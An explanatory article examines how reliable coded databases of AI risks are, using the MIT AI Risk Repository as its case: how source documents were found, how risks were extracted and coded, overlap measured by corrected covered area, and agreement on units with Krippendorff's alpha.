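# How reliable are coded databases of AI risks? Sources, coding decisions, agreement measures and reporting

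## What a coded database of AI risks is and how one is made

A coded database of AI risks is a table in which each row holds one risk already described in a published source, along with labels for the kind of risk it is. These labels, called codes, come from a fixed set of categories. They let a reader find every risk related to privacy, for example, or calculate what share of the published risks involves misuse by criminals.

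The people who build such a table take most of the risks from papers and reports that contain organised lists of them. They copy the items into one spreadsheet and sort them. This makes the work a meta-review, which is a systematic review of other reviews, frameworks or taxonomies instead of experiments or surveys. Each published list they use is called a source document, and each row of the spreadsheet is called an entry.

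The main example is the AI Risk Repository, which a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first released in August 2024. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The AI Risk Repository* that they built it because researchers had produced many lists of AI risks without coordinating, and the heading "privacy" might cover different harms in different lists. Of the 65 documents the team had gathered by March 2025, only eight explicitly defined "risk".

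The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the Repository, says that its users include policymakers and companies and that the International AI Safety Report cites its work. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) presents a web tool that also lets users browse AI incidents and governance documents under the same categories as the risks. Many readers will therefore see the team's figures without seeing the spreadsheet, such as the finding that 42 percent of the risks come from the decisions or actions of AI systems and 38 percent from those of people. How far readers can rely on these figures depends on how the team filled in the spreadsheet.

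### Finding the documents

Slattery and colleagues registered their plan in advance and, on 4 April 2024, searched Scopus (a large index of academic papers) and seven preprint servers. They looked for records that combined a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a term such as "risk" or "harm". The search and experts' suggestions together produced 17,288 unique records.

Two of the authors therefore screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from its users' yes-or-no decisions and moves the remaining records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. Their main criterion for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row. They screened 7,945 records, and nobody on the team looked at the other 9,343. This shortcut is common, but it depends on the ranking. The team had named four key papers that a decent search should find. The first ranking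 model found three of them but placed the fourth several thousand records further down. The authors attributed this to a bug and switched to a different model, which brought up the missing paper within its first two records.

After checks on small samples, one person read the 91 remaining documents, and 43 qualified. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from reference lists and later citations, and 9 from experts. A second team that reran only the database search would have found fewer than half of the source documents.

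The rules for which documents qualify matter at least as much as the search. The team wanted broad lists, so it excluded documents about a single country, industry, AI tool or category of risk. It also excluded documents that weren't in English or that only discussed other people's frameworks. It added two of its exclusion rules, including the one about single categories of risk, after registering the plan. These rules are defensible for a general map of AI risks, but they mean that a specialist paper on unfair decision-making contributes no entries, however good it is, and that the Repository's count of discrimination risks includes only those described in general lists.

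Since the first release, the team has found new documents through recommendations. It emails authors whose documents it has included, asks experts in conversation and keeps a public form open. Between May 2024 and March 2025, it received 44 suggestions and accepted 22. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one reviewer screens each suggestion, and the spreadsheet publicly lists every acceptance and rejection.

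| Version | Released | Source documents | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

Even the Repository's totals need careful reading. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reported about 200 new risk categories in version 4, but the published totals before and after differ by only 113. The team may have merged or deleted older rows, or counted categories differently. The announcement also ends with a standard description of the Repository that still gives the figures for version 3.

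### From documents to rows

The next step is extraction. Slattery and colleagues made a template with columns for the document's details, the name and description of each risk category and subcategory, and the page number. They tested it on a few documents, adjusted it, and worked through the rest individually, meeting to settle conflicts.

Their guiding rule was to record each risk as its authors had presented it, without interpretation. They borrowed this rule from grounded theory, a tradition in social research that builds concepts up from the material. If a report splits misinformation into four subcategories, the extractor keeps those four. Each entry is therefore a category or subcategory from one document's list rather than a distinct danger, and a danger that many documents mention can appear in many entries.

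Every entry keeps a link to its source, with the quotation and page number, so anyone who doubts a code can read the passage it was based on.

### Building the categories

The team developed its categories using best-fit framework synthesis, which is quicker than reading all the extracted risks and inventing categories from nothing. Carroll and colleagues had demonstrated the method in a medical review in 2011. Reviewers first choose the taxonomy that best suits their purpose from those they have found, and use it to code a sample of entries. They then look for themes among the entries that do not fit, and add, split or redefine categories to include them. They code further samples with the revised taxonomy, revising it again as needed, until the categories can hold all the relevant entries.

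Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies, one for causes and another for hazards and harms, because no single scheme could fit all the source documents. Some documents sorted risks by how or when they arise, with headings like "Diffusion of responsibility", while others sorted them by the particular hazard or harm, with headings like "Noisy Training Data".

To classify causes, it started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which was simple, clearly defined and much cited. Yampolskiy asked when an AI system becomes dangerous (before or after deployment) and what makes it dangerous (someone's purpose, someone's mistake, the environment or the system itself). The two times and four causes combine to make eight "paths". Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under Path B, which covers danger caused on purpose after deployment.

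When the team tried this on its entries, the second question turned out to be doing two jobs, since it asked both who caused the danger and whether they meant to. The authors split it. After three rounds they had the Causal Taxonomy, which puts three questions to every entry:

- **Entity:** does the risk come from a decision or action by a human, by an AI system, or is it Other?
- **Intent:** is it the expected outcome of pursuing some goal (Intentional), an unexpected one (Unintentional), or Other?
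- **Timing:** does it occur before deployment, after deployment, or is it Other?

In the final version, "Other" combines two levels that were separate in an early draft, "both" and "unclear". An entry about the energy that generative models consume is Other on Timing because the consumption happens both before and after deployment. An entry that reads "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" is Other because the text doesn't give a time. A quarter of the entries in the 2026 version are Other on Timing, and a reader can't tell from the code alone which of the two situations applies.

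The team based its Domain Taxonomy, which classifies hazards and harms, on a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. The 2022 taxonomy had six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It covered only language models, so many risks did not fit. The most common of these concerned the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on their security, and races between developers or failures of governance. The team added a seventh domain and several new subdomains to cover these risks. Late in the process, it split one subdomain in two to separate AI systems that pursue their own goals from those that only have dangerous abilities. The 2025 revision added a 24th subdomain for risks that arise when several AI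 systems interact.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination; 1.2 toxic content; 1.3 unequal performance across groups |
| 2 Privacy and security | 2.1 compromise of privacy; 2.2 attacks on AI systems and weak points in their security |
| 3 Misinformation | 3.1 AI systems that misinform people; 3.2 pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4 Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and other mass harm; 4.3 scams, fraud and manipulation for personal gain |
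| 5 Human-computer interaction | 5.1 relying on AI too much or using it unsafely; 5.2 people losing control over their own decisions |
| 6 Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6.1 concentration of power; 6.2 inequality and worse employment; 6.3 human work losing its value; 6.4 races between developers or states; 6.5 failures of governance; 6.6 damage to the environment |
| 7 AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI whose goals conflict with people's; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 unreliable or inadequate performance; 7.4 opaque decision-making; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks |

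The numbering above follows the paper. On the project's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, fraud is 4.2 and weapons are 4.3, so anyone who merges files from the two sources by number alone could mislabel fraud risks as weapons risks.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing taxonomy imposes a "lens" that later revisions do not entirely remove. In the first version, the team could place 91 percent of the 777 extracted risks in the Domain Taxonomy and 86 percent in the Causal Taxonomy. These rates are weak evidence that someone else would find the categories equally workable with new material, because the team had revised both taxonomies until they fitted these same risks. The two taxonomies they started from were also among the source documents, so the risks taken from those documents were always likely to fit.

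### Coding and counting

One entry contains the claim that the software toolchain for building large language models (LLMs) is complex and "could bring threats to the developed LLM". Slattery and colleagues explain that its code for Entity is Other because either humans or AI could exploit the toolchain. The entry belongs in category 2.2 of the Domain Taxonomy, security vulnerabilities and attacks, whose definition explicitly mentions software development toolchains.

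The paper uses the sentence to illustrate only Entity, but it can also be coded for the other two causal questions, Intent and Timing. The text mentions no intention, so Intent should be Other. Timing is harder to code. A strict coder would choose Other again, since the text doesn't specify a time. A coder who reasons that toolchains belong to development would choose Pre-deployment, which does not clearly break the rule against interpretation.

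The two taxonomies also handle mixed cases differently. If an entry covers two levels of a causal question, the coder writes Other. The authors say that their domains overlap, but the spreadsheet allows only one domain per entry, so the coder has to choose the most relevant one. AI-generated disinformation, for example, touches both misinformation and misuse.

Once the entries are coded, a category can be measured by its share of all entries or by the share of documents that mention it at least once. The two can differ greatly. In the version with 65 documents, inequality and worse employment made up 3 percent of entries, and so did multi-agent risks. But 41 percent of the documents mentioned inequality and employment, while only 5 percent, or about three documents, mentioned multi-agent risks. Neither count measures how likely or how serious a risk is, and the database comes with a warning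 against reading an entry as an endorsement.

### Who did the coding

In the 2024 paper, Slattery and colleagues reported that one author extracted all the risks and another coded them. In the 2026 article, they name five people who extracted risks and three who coded them, with one reviewer for each entry. The two accounts differ on the size of the team, but in both, a single person decided each code and discussed it with colleagues where that seemed useful.

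In updates from version 2 onward, a single author does both the extraction and the coding, the MIT AI Risk Initiative explained in December 2024. If the team has kept to this, it applies to roughly 950 of the 1,725 entries. A separate coder would read each extracted passage afresh and might notice a misreading, but someone who does both jobs carries it into the coding. The coder flags unclear entries for the team to discuss, which helps when the coder is unsure but doesn't catch mistakes the coder was confident about.

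The authors acknowledge that this method leaves room for error and subjective bias. In the 2026 article, they also admit that no formal study has tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomies.

Such a study would measure reliability, the degree to which repeating the coding gives the same result. This differs from validity, the degree to which the codes or counts represent what people take them to represent. A database can be reliable without being valid. For example, Slattery and colleagues note that some authors who write about bias ultimately hold human developers responsible, but phrase the risk as "the model generates…". The Repository's coders follow the text's presentation, so they code the Entity as AI. In the first version, 82 percent of the entries on unfair discrimination had AI as their Entity, and 10 percent had Human.

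Suppose two coders independently coded a hundred entries worded like that. Both would code all hundred as "AI", so they would agree perfectly. Their count would accurately record how people phrase these risks, but it would be a badly wrong measure of who those authors blame for discrimination. Recoding the entries under the same rule would not reveal the error.

People who build a database like this can introduce errors when they choose the documents, when they decide where one risk ends and the next begins (content analysts call this unitizing), and when they assign each entry to a category. A second coder who works through the finished rows can expose only the errors in category assignment.

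## Whether the source documents are independent of one another

The share of documents that mention a risk does not show whether researchers identified it independently. Suppose ten researchers each list the risks they think AI poses without reading anyone else's list, and all ten include loss of privacy. If instead one researcher wrote a list that included loss of privacy and the other nine copied it into their own papers with small changes of wording, all ten lists would still include it. In both cases, a database built from the lists would hold ten entries on privacy, and its makers would report that 100 percent of documents mention it.

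A reader learns more from ten independent lists than from one list and nine copies, which show only what one person thought and that nine others found it worth repeating. The difference is largest for unusual risks. Suppose any researcher working alone has a three-in-ten chance of listing a particular risk. The chance that ten independent researchers all list it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If nine of them copy the tenth, the chance is three in ten.

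Reviewers call the extent to which sources repeat the same underlying material "overlap". Most documents are neither fully independent nor outright copies, since authors read each other's work, keep some items, drop others and add their own. The AI Risk Repository's team excluded papers that only discuss other people's frameworks, which removes outright copies. But a paper that rearranges an older list and adds two items still qualifies as a new framework.

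### Repeated authors and borrowed lists

Nine of the Repository's 74 source documents come from four lead authors. Laura Weidinger of DeepMind has three (2021, 2022 and 2023). Bernd Wirtz, who studies public administration in Germany, has two (2020 and 2022), as do Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (2022 and 2023) and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024 and 2025). Bengio's are the interim and full editions of the International AI Safety Report. Weidinger's 2021 preprint and 2022 conference paper have the same first ten authors, in a different order.

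Lead authors' names are only a rough guide to whether documents are independent. Two documents are led by someone named Zhang, but these are different people, one from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the other from Tsinghua University. Nahema Marchal leads a 2024 source document and is a co-author of two others, led by Weidinger and Toby Shevlane. Two of the Repository's authors also helped to write source documents: Risto Uuk led one from 2025, and Stephen Casper is a co-author of Bengio's interim report. The International AI Safety Report cites the Repository, so a future edition could take some of its headings from there. If the team then added that edition as a source, some of the Repository's own headings would be counted again as if they came from a separate document.

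The visible repetition of lead authors has little effect on the percentages. Only 12 source documents mention unequal performance across groups, and Weidinger is the lead author of three of them. Counting those three as one document lowers the share from 16 to 14 percent. The change would be smaller for a subdomain that most documents mention.

Borrowing between different teams is a bigger worry. It is probably common, and it can't be detected from a list of names. Of the first 43 source documents, Slattery and colleagues classed 16 as narrative reviews or surveys of existing literature, six as systematic reviews and two as scoping reviews, so 24 were written to collect other people's work. By the MIT AI Risk Initiative's descriptions, seven of the 13 documents it added in December 2024 are also reviews or syntheses of research. Many of these reviews could have drawn on Weidinger's 2021 preprint,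 which had 1,106 citations by November 2025, more than any other source document for which the team could find a figure.

Some documents draw on their own data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's December 2025 additions include a taxonomy that Li and colleagues built from 499 reported incidents involving generative AI, and another that researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, built from 135 chatbot incidents. These taxonomies come closer to independent observation, although some incidents may be in both collections.

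### The corrected covered area

Medical researchers met this problem earlier because they often write overviews, which are reviews of existing reviews. If two reviews include the same drug trial, an overview that adds up their results counts the same patients twice. In *Overviews of Reviews*, a chapter of the handbook that many medical reviewers follow, Pollock, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) warn that double counting gives some studies too much weight and makes the combined estimate look more precise than it is.

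In *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014) examined 60 medical overviews. In the median overview, a quarter of the studies appeared in more than one review, yet 28 of the overviews did not mention overlap. Pieper and colleagues proposed a way to measure it.

They start with a grid called a citation matrix, which has a row for each study and a column for each review. A mark in a cell means that the review includes the study. The obvious measure is the share of cells with a mark, but it goes wrong at the bottom of the scale. Two reviews of five studies each, with none in common, fill 10 of 20 cells, which gives 50 percent where there is no overlap at all. The cause is that every study has at least one mark, or it would not be in the grid. Pieper and colleagues therefore subtract one mark per row from both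 the top and the bottom of the fraction. The result is the corrected covered area, or CCA:

CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r)

Here N is the total number of marks, r is the number of rows (different studies) and c is the number of columns (reviews). The fraction is the number of repeats that occurred divided by the number that could have occurred. The CCA is zero when the reviews share no studies and 100 percent when they all include the same studies.

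The same arithmetic works for lists of risks. Say that three documents contain 18 mentions of 10 different risks. Ten of the mentions are the first appearance of a risk, which leaves eight repeats. Each of the ten risks could have appeared in two more documents, so 20 repeats were possible:

CCA = (18 − 10) / (10 × 3 − 10) = 8 / 20 = 40 percent

Pieper and colleagues call a CCA of up to 5 percent slight, 6 to 10 moderate, 11 to 15 high and anything above that very high. The median CCA across the 60 overviews they examined was 4 percent.

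One long document can hide a lot of overlap among the others. *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* gives an example in which three reviews include the same five studies and a fourth includes 50 others. The corrected covered area (CCA) is 100 percent for the three identical reviews but only 6.1 percent for all four. If the fourth review had 1,000 studies, the CCA would be 0.3 percent. Something similar could happen in a risk database, since one of the Repository's source documents presents a taxonomy with more than 300 categories. The paper sensibly suggests reporting the CCA for each pair of reviews as well as for the whole set.

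### Adapting the measure to lists of risks

A medical study has a title and a list of authors, so it is usually easy to see when two reviews include the same one. Risks have no such identifiers, so whoever fills in the grid has to decide whether "privacy leakage" and "disclosure of personal data" belong in one row or two. In the example with 18 mentions in three documents, someone who rarely merges risks might count 14 different ones, which gives a CCA of 14 percent, while someone who merges them more readily might count eight, which gives 63 percent.

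Using the Repository's 24 subdomains as rows would avoid these decisions, and the team has already published a table showing which documents cover which subdomains. The team found no risks it could code in two of the 74 documents, and the table has 607 marks for the other 72. The formula gives a CCA of 34 percent, more than double the level that Pieper and colleagues call very high.

This figure gives almost no information about copying. With 72 columns, the CCA is very close to the average share of subdomains that a document covers, which is 35 percent. It would be exactly the same if each document covered the same number of subdomains but they were chosen at random, provided that every subdomain came up at least once.

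Pairs of documents are more useful because their CCA can be compared with the value expected by chance. The table below gives the CCA for pairs with the same lead author. The last column gives the approximate CCA if each document's subdomains were chosen at random, with the number it covers unchanged.

| Pair | Subdomains covered by each | Shared | CCA | CCA by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger 2022 and 2023 | 13 and 15 | 13 | 87% | 41% |
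| Bengio 2024 and 2025 | 11 and 11 | 10 | 83% | 30% |
| Wirtz 2020 and 2022 | 7 and 14 | 7 | 50% | 24% |
| Hendrycks 2022 and 2023 | 6 and 6 | 3 | 33% | 14% |

The figures for overlap expected by chance are somewhat too low, because some subdomains appear in most documents. Even so, the two Weidinger documents look like successive versions of one list, as do the two Bengio documents. Wirtz's later paper covers every subdomain in the earlier one and twice as many in total. The two Hendrycks documents share only three subdomains, so having the same lead author is not enough reason to merge documents.

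Two reviews that include the same trial contain the same data, but two frameworks may list the same risk either because one author copied the other or because both reached the same conclusion independently. The corrected covered area (CCA) can't distinguish these cases. It would be 100 percent if every expert independently listed the same risks, even though their agreement would be excellent evidence.

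A team could detect which documents borrow from the same few papers by filling the rows with the works that each document cites as the origin of its risks. That is closer to what Pieper and colleagues had in mind, but it would be slow, because someone would have to read all 74 reference lists and work out which citations had supplied the risks.

Anyone measuring overlap also has to decide how to count versions of the same work. Pieper and colleagues treated each publication as separate even when several reported one study, and they acknowledge that this probably made them underestimate overlap. In a risk database the versions are columns, so Weidinger's documents could count as three columns or one. *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions* found that such choices change the CCA. So does the treatment of cells that nobody could have filled, such as a 2020 study in the column of a 2016 review.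 Similarly, a 2016 AI framework could not have included risks from chatbots that did not yet exist. The same paper notes that nobody has explored the basis for the usual cut-offs between slight, moderate and high overlap. It's probably best to ignore these cut-offs for lists of risks.

### A starting taxonomy taken from the sources

The Domain Taxonomy started from one of its own source documents, Weidinger's 2022 paper. Slattery and colleagues also used definitions from Weidinger's 2021 and 2023 documents in their first round of coding, so entries from all three were almost certain to fit the taxonomy.

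Overlap among the three Weidinger documents has little direct effect on the claim that 91 percent of the original 777 risks fitted the taxonomy. If a tenth of those risks came from these documents and all of them fitted, the rate for the rest would still be about 90 percent. Other authors who borrowed from Weidinger would add to the effect, but nobody knows how many did.

The choice of starting taxonomy probably has more effect on how the entries are distributed across domains. The team added a domain called "AI system safety, failures and limitations" to Weidinger's six areas, and it is now the largest, with 26 percent of entries. A team that started from a taxonomy of catastrophic risks might have split system safety into three or four domains and combined discrimination, toxic content and misinformation into one. A different domain would then be the largest, even with the same entries.

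Documents added after the team built the taxonomy are a better test of how well its categories fit. Since the first release, the team has added 31 documents and roughly 950 entries, and has needed only one new subdomain, for multi-agent risks. This is decent evidence that the categories are broad enough. It would be stronger if coders recorded how well each entry fitted, because they choose the single most relevant category, and a poor fit can look the same as a perfect one.

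### How selection makes the documents more alike

The Repository's documents were not sampled independently, which would have meant finding each one without help from the others. Only 21 of the 74 came from the database search. If the latest additions arrived like the earlier ones, the other 53, or 72 percent, came through citations or personal suggestions. This is a good way to find relevant work that a database search misses, but experts tend to recommend what people in their own circles read and write.

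The screening software may have had a similar effect. The first ranking model used word frequencies, so it favoured records worded like those the screeners had already accepted. But the included documents use varied language, and some discuss "AI ethics" or "social impacts" where others write of risks. A relevant paper with unusual vocabulary could easily have been among the 9,343 records that nobody read. The second model reduced this danger by comparing the meanings of sentences. The stopping rules are meant to catch 95 percent of the relevant records that the search retrieved, which excludes any paper without "risk", "harm" or "hazard" in its title, abstract or keywords.

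The search also excluded papers that weren't in English before they reached the screeners, so there is no record of how many the team missed. Among the first 43 documents, 12 had a corresponding author in the United States, eight in China, six in the United Kingdom, five in Germany and none in Africa. Chinese researchers are fairly well represented, but only through work available in English.

The preference for broad frameworks also favours second-hand accounts, which are the documents most likely to overlap. A study of diagnostic errors in hospitals, or of bias in hiring software, may contain first-hand evidence. The rules exclude such a study because it covers one sector or one category of risk, but they can admit a survey that summarises it.

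After registering its plan, the team added two rules, the one about single categories of risk and another that excludes documents about the sources of risk or the process of assessing it. Researchers register their plans so that they can't adjust the rules after seeing what they find. The danger is smaller here than in a drug trial, because the team had no hypothesis to protect and disclosed the change. The team added the rules to keep only the most relevant documents.

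Still, both rules leave a lot to judgement, and the results look uneven. The set includes a paper called "Sources of Risk of AI Systems", presumably because the team meant to exclude only abstract discussions of sources. It includes a paper on harm to nonhuman animals and a report on multi-agent risks, each of which covers just one of the 24 subdomains. It also includes a summary report on a credit-risk model, one of the two documents with no codable risks. Each decision may be defensible, but the team excluded specialist papers on discrimination and included a specialist report on multi-agent risks, so the shares of those two subjects are hard to compare.

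### Missing definitions and methods

Few of the source documents define risk, and those that do define it differently. Three of the first 43 gave a definition. One defined risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, another as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood, and the third as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. Under the third definition, a dangerous system that nobody is exposed to poses no risk. In 19 of the 43 documents, the authors did not explicitly say what type of AI they meant.

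Most of the documents also don't explain in detail how their authors arrived at their lists. A reader often can't tell whether the authors consulted experts, studied incidents, read other frameworks or simply thought about the question. Without that information, the reader can't determine whether two lists are independent.

Medical reviewers try to account for weak sources by grading them. Pollock and colleagues expect anyone writing an overview to assess the quality of every review they include, and allow them to exclude poor ones. The Repository's published method doesn't include a quality assessment, so a mention in a thin report counts as much as a mention in a careful one.

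The medical checklists would not transfer well, because they cover things like clinical trials. But Slattery and colleagues refer to standards for a good taxonomy, which should have distinct categories that cover the whole subject, and no more categories than necessary. They say that AI risk taxonomies in general fall short of these standards. They could score each source document against the standards, note whether its authors explained their method, and let users filter the entries by the result.

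### Whether a catalogue should keep the repeats

Someone might object that the Repository is a catalogue of published frameworks and is therefore supposed to record repetition. If three documents by Weidinger mention privacy, deleting two of them would make the catalogue less accurate.

Medical practice gives this objection some support. Pollock and colleagues say that when an overview's purpose is to describe the existing reviews, it may be appropriate to include all the relevant ones regardless of overlap. For example, *The combined impact of chemical and non-chemical stressors on adverse health outcomes* measured overlap with the CCA but still presented the results of every review, because its purpose was to describe the available evidence.

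The objection is right about which documents to keep, because users may want to see how a framework changed and need the older versions to do so. But Pollock and colleagues also ask authors who keep overlapping reviews to report how much overlap there is and to discuss the limits this creates. If the repeats stay in, the percentages measure how often broad, English-language frameworks list a subject, including when they took it from one another. This is a measure of the attention a subject gets, which may not reflect its importance.

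Even as a measure of attention, the counts depend on the selection rules. In 2024, Slattery and colleagues described AI welfare and rights as "relatively underexplored" because it made up less than 1 percent of entries. Its share is still below 1 percent in the 2026 version, and only 3 percent of documents mention it. Yet the 2026 article cites *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report entirely about the subject, which is not among the 74 source documents. The rule against documents on a single category of risk would normally exclude such a report. A subject that researchers discuss mainly in specialist work will therefore look neglected in the Repository, even if they write about it often.

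## What counts as one risk

Before coding, a team must decide how many risks each page contains, a step called unitizing. Two teams could therefore build databases of very different sizes from the same 74 source documents. Unlike a coding error, which puts the wrong label on a row, a unitizing error changes the number of rows and so affects every percentage calculated from them.

*Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014) describes three operations: cutting a text into segments, selecting the segments that help answer the research question, and assigning those segments to categories. Only the first two determine the number of rows in a database. They can be difficult even when a text looks orderly. For example, an extractor working from a text with numbered headings still has to choose which level of heading counts as a risk.

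### Categories and subcategories

Suppose a framework has a category called "Fraud" with five subcategories: voice cloning, phishing, fake reviews, forged documents and investment scams. An extractor gets one entry by copying only the main category, five by copying only the subcategories, and six by copying both levels. In the last case, the "Fraud" entry covers the same risks as the other five combined.

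If a second document lists a single privacy risk, fraud makes up 50 percent of the entries when the extractor copies only the main category, 83 percent with only the five subcategories and 86 percent with both levels. The share of documents that mention fraud is 50 percent in every case.

The Repository includes both levels, so it can have separate entries for "Privacy risks" and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", although the second is a case of the first. Yet Slattery and colleagues describe their 1,725 entries as "distinct risks" in their introduction. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, described the 1,612 entries in the April 2025 version as "unique". Both figures count rows, and different rows can cover the same risk.

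Some entries aren't risks by the team's own definition, which is the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. The team excluded 87 entries for this reason when it applied the Causal Taxonomy. One source document, for example, had a heading "Governance - Regulation" but didn't explain how regulation was a risk. Another 136 entries contained too little information to code. The team was right to keep these rows in the database, since they record what the documents contain, but they make 1,725 a poor count of the AI risks researchers have identified.

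### One name for two risks, two names for one

An extractor can't treat each name as a separate risk, because one name can refer to different risks. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data, or to people's freedom from government surveillance. Merging entries by name would combine these two dangers, even though they have different causes.

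It is just as common for one risk to have two names. "Hallucination" and "confabulation" both describe a language model stating falsehoods as fact, but someone counting names would count them as two risks. Psychologists call this mistake the jangle fallacy. The jingle fallacy is the opposite mistake of assuming that different things are the same because they share a name.

The Domain Taxonomy helps with the first problem if the entry has a decent description. A coder can place leaks of training data in subdomain 2.1 (compromised privacy) and government surveillance in subdomain 4.1 (disinformation, surveillance and influence). An entry that reads only "Privacy risks" gives the coder much less information.

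The taxonomy doesn't remove duplicates, though. If one document lists hallucination and another lists confabulation, a coder will correctly put both in subdomain 3.1, on false or misleading information, which then has two entries for the same risk.

### Counting entries and counting documents

Counting documents instead of entries can change which subject looks more prominent. In the 2026 tables, toxic content makes up 8 percent of entries and unfair discrimination 6 percent, but 63 percent of the documents mention unfair discrimination and only 33 percent mention toxic content.

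This is probably because authors divide toxic content more finely. It splits easily into kinds such as hate speech, violent content, pornography and profanity, and an author designing safety tests for a chatbot has good reason to list each one separately. The documents that mention toxic content, 24 in all, average about five entries each on it, while those that mention unfair discrimination average about two on that.

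Multi-agent risks are a more extreme case. They make up 3 percent of entries but appear in only five documents, or 7 percent of the total. The percentages that Slattery and colleagues give for this subdomain are consistent with a total of 53 entries, an average of more than ten per document. One of the five, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, is entirely about multi-agent risks. The other four must each supply at least one entry, so Hammond's report supplies at most 49. Forty-nine entries would be under 3 percent of the database but nearly all of the subdomain.

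The largest taxonomy doesn't necessarily contribute the most entries to a database. A 2024 taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues, the source document with more than 300 categories, was one of 13 documents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative added in version 2. Together, the 13 documents added about 300 entries. The team can't have given each of Zeng's categories its own row in that version, because that would have left almost no entries for the other 12 documents. Someone must have stopped at a higher level of the taxonomy, which was a sensible unitizing decision but had a large effect on the counts.

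The number of entries per document has also varied widely between versions. It averaged 18 in the first version and about 23 for the documents added in the second. The nine documents added in version 3 supplied about 600 entries, or 67 each, so 12 percent of the source documents account for roughly a third of the database. These nine may be longer and more detailed than the others, or the extractor may have divided them more finely. Either way, the subjects they cover in detail gained a larger share of the entries.

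One remedy is to weight every document equally. The calculation below gives each of the 72 documents with codable risks one vote, split evenly among the subdomains it covers. For example, a document that covers four subdomains gives each a quarter of a vote.

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of documents | Share of equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 6% | 63% | 7% |
| Toxic content | 8% | 33% | 4% |
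| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% | 2% |

If each document gets an equal vote, split evenly among the subdomains it covers, toxic content loses half its share and falls well below unfair discrimination. The even split is an approximation, because the published tables list which subdomains a document covers but not how many entries it has in each. Anyone with the public spreadsheet could split the votes in proportion to the entries.

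Equal weighting introduces its own distortion by favouring narrow documents. The whole vote for Hammond's report goes to multi-agent risks, while the vote for the broadest document in the set is split among 20 subdomains. Hammond's report accounts for one of the 1.3 votes for multi-agent risks, and without it their share would fall from 1.8 to 0.4 percent.

For most purposes, the share of documents is probably a safer figure than the share of entries, because it depends less on an extractor's row-by-row decisions. It also avoids a problem with the share of entries, which partly measures how finely authors divide a subject. Still, none of these counts is the correct one. The share of documents counts a passing mention the same as a 50-page analysis, and it rises when taxonomy designers broaden a category.

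Counting documents instead of companies sometimes makes little difference. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in the annual reports of companies listed in the United Kingdom. A company can file the same report in two formats, so the 2025 data had 1,561 documents from only 884 companies. AI risks appeared in 41.2 percent of the documents and in the reports of 41.6 percent of the companies. In the incomplete data for 2026, however, the figures were 66.4 percent of documents and 72.0 percent of companies. It's hard to know in advance whether the unit will matter, so it is worth calculating both percentages.

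### Measuring agreement on units

To find out whether unitizing is reliable, two people have to divide the same text without seeing each other's work. Here is an invented sentence from a source document:

"Chatbots can leak personal data, repeat private conversations and invent medical advice."

Suppose Ana and Ben each mark two risks. Ana treats "leak personal data, repeat private conversations" as one privacy risk and "invent medical advice" as another. Ben counts "leak personal data" and "repeat private conversations" as separate risks, and leaves out the medical advice because he considers it a fault rather than a risk.

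The oldest measure of agreement on units is U, which the social scientist Harold Guetzkow introduced in 1950. It compares only the number of units that each person found:

U = (larger number − smaller number) / (sum of the two numbers)

Ana and Ben each found two units, so U is 0 / 4 = 0, which means no disagreement, even though they marked no units in common. Krippendorff criticizes the measure because it doesn't show what the coders counted.

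Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing takes account of where the units are. It compares the disagreement between two people with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 when the units match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. It can be negative if people disagree systematically.

The observed disagreement is the average difference between units. For two overlapping units, the difference is the number of words that belong to only one of them. Ana's six-word privacy unit overlaps with both of Ben's three-word units, with a difference of three words each time. A unit that the other person left out completely counts as twice its length, so the medical advice unit adds six. The average is (3 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 4.

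The expected disagreement is what the average difference would be if the units fell at random places in the text. When nobody has assigned categories yet, Krippendorff's formula simplifies to the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. The four units have lengths of 6, 3, 3 and 3 words, so the expected disagreement is 63 / 15 = 4.2. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 / 4.2, or about 0.05, which is barely better than chance.

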